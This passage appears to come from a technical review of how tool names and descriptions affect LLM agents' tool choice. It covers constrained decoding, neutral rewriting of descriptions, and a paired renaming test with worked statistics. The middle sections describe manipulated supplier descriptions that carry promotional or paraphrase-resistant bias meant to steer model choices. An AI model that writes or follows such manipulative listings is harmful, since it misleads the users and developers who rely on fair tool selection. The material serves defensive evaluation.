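Small models often call tools that don't exist. Constrained decoding can rule out these names, which is a simpler remedy than renaming the tools. On RoTBench, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for the new names alone. Combining new names with clearer descriptions gave the best RoTBench results for most of the models Lee and colleagues tested.

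### Rewriting descriptions neutrally

Tools from outside suppliers may have descriptions that are advertisements. Sneh and colleagues asked models to rewrite the descriptions objectively before choosing a tool. They first tried this in a replication of Faghih and colleagues' experiment with two copies of the same tool. Without rewriting, models used the copy with promotional claims up to about 6.5 times as often as the original. With rewriting, they used the original 1.18 times as often as the promotional copy.

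Rewriting was less effective in the main experiment, where models chose from groups of five services. Across six models, it reduced the average share of choices that went to tools with added promotional claims from 65% to 27%, still above the even split of 20%. For tools with revised names and descriptions, the share fell only from 56% to 39%.

When the revisions took the rewriting into account, the average share rose again to 49%. The rewriting left the names unchanged, which may explain some of the remaining advantage. But the instructions for revising the listings also asked for bias written as factual-sounding claims that would survive a paraphrase. A test with both neutral names and rewritten descriptions would show how much the names contributed.

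Sneh and colleagues also tried to detect manipulated descriptions by measuring how predictable their wording was. This didn't work, because the manipulated descriptions were about as predictable as ordinary ones.

### The cost of ignoring names

Good names contain true information, which a model would lose by ignoring them. Training on code with anonymized names made summaries of well-named code worse, and heavy masking of names slowed learning in *Hammer*. Elder and colleagues saw failures with their general tools under placeholder names and concluded that developers should use specific, meaningful vocabulary.

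Tajdini and colleagues' method also seems to reduce performance in longer conversations. In unaltered simulated retail tasks, Qwen3.5-4B averaged a reward of 66.7 out of 100 after ordinary training with the original names, but 57.3 after their training with neutral labels. In airline tasks, the scores were 76 and 68. The samples were small, especially for the airline tasks, and the experiment doesn't show whether the labels or the training caused the drop. One possible reason is that a label like `function_07` gives the model little information about what it did several steps earlier.

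For a team's own tools, correcting misleading names and improving descriptions therefore makes more sense than hiding every name. Hiding names is easier to justify for tools from suppliers the team doesn't trust. Even then, the descriptions have to be complete and accurate, because the model will depend on them more. An agent that can read or run the code can also check a name against what the code does, but the experiments on renamed repositories suggest that this can take many extra steps.

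### A test for a team's own interface

A team can measure how much its agent depends on names by running the same tasks with original, anonymous and misleading names. For an email service, the names might be:

| What the tool does | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | `send_email` | `tool_kv` | `save_draft` |
| Saves a draft | `save_draft` | `tool_bm` | `send_email` |

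The test works as follows:

1. **Collect tasks.** Use realistic requests with results that software can check, such as whether the right person received a message. The check must not depend on the names.
2. **Translate the names.** Put a layer of software between the agent and the tools, so that the tools themselves don't change. Keep the facts in the descriptions the same, but replace any mention of the old names, including those in examples and error messages.
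3. **Balance the order.** Reverse the tool list for half the tasks, chosen at random, and use the same order for a given task in all three versions. Otherwise, a preference for the first tool could look like an effect of its name.
4. **Run every version.** Keep the model, its settings and the prompt the same. Use a test copy of the service, because an agent that follows a false name could send a message that the user only wanted to save.
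5. **Compare each task with itself.** Count the tasks that succeed in one version and fail in the other, and record which tool the agent called when it failed.

Step 2 can take some work. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) tested a method for finding tools using opaque names, and had to replace 3,220 mentions of names in the documentation alone. The method still beat its rival by about 11 points, so matching names couldn't explain its advantage.

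Suppose a team runs 200 tasks and gets these results. The numbers are invented.

| | Succeeds with anonymous names | Fails with anonymous names |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with original names** | 140 | 24 |
| **Fails with original names** | 12 | 24 |

The agent succeeds in 164 tasks with the original names and 152 with anonymous ones, a drop from 82% to 76%. Only the 36 tasks with different results tell the team whether renaming mattered. If it had no effect, about half of them should have changed in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from that even split:

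(24 − 12)² / (24 + 12) = 144 / 36 = 4.0

The corresponding p-value is about 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points, so the effect could be negligible or large. An exact version of the test, which is safer with so few changed tasks, gives a p-value of about 0.065. This result is a reason for the team to run more tasks.

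The 82% and 76% come from the same tasks, so they should be compared task by task. Treating them as results from separate sets of tasks would give a p-value of about 0.14, because it ignores that most tasks had the same result in both versions. A team that also tests misleading names should correct for making two comparisons. Shen and colleagues used the Holm correction in their type-inference test. With two comparisons, it requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 before either result counts as significant.

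The team should also run the original version twice. If 30 tasks change their result between two identical runs, 36 changes after renaming is not an unusual number, although it would still matter if far more tasks went from pass to fail than the reverse.

If anonymous names lower the success rate, the descriptions probably lack facts that the original names supply. If only misleading names lower it, the descriptions are probably sufficient, but the agent still follows a name that contradicts them. The calls recorded in step 5 can confirm that the misleading names are causing the errors. An agent that calls the draft tool because it is now named `send_email` has been misled by that name, while calls to unrelated tools suggest general confusion.

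Misleading names may still harm an agent's performance even if a trial finds no statistically significant drop. If the 36 changed tasks had split 21 to 15, for example, the drop would have been three points, with a p-value of about 0.32. A real loss of that size could matter in a service that handles thousands of requests a day.
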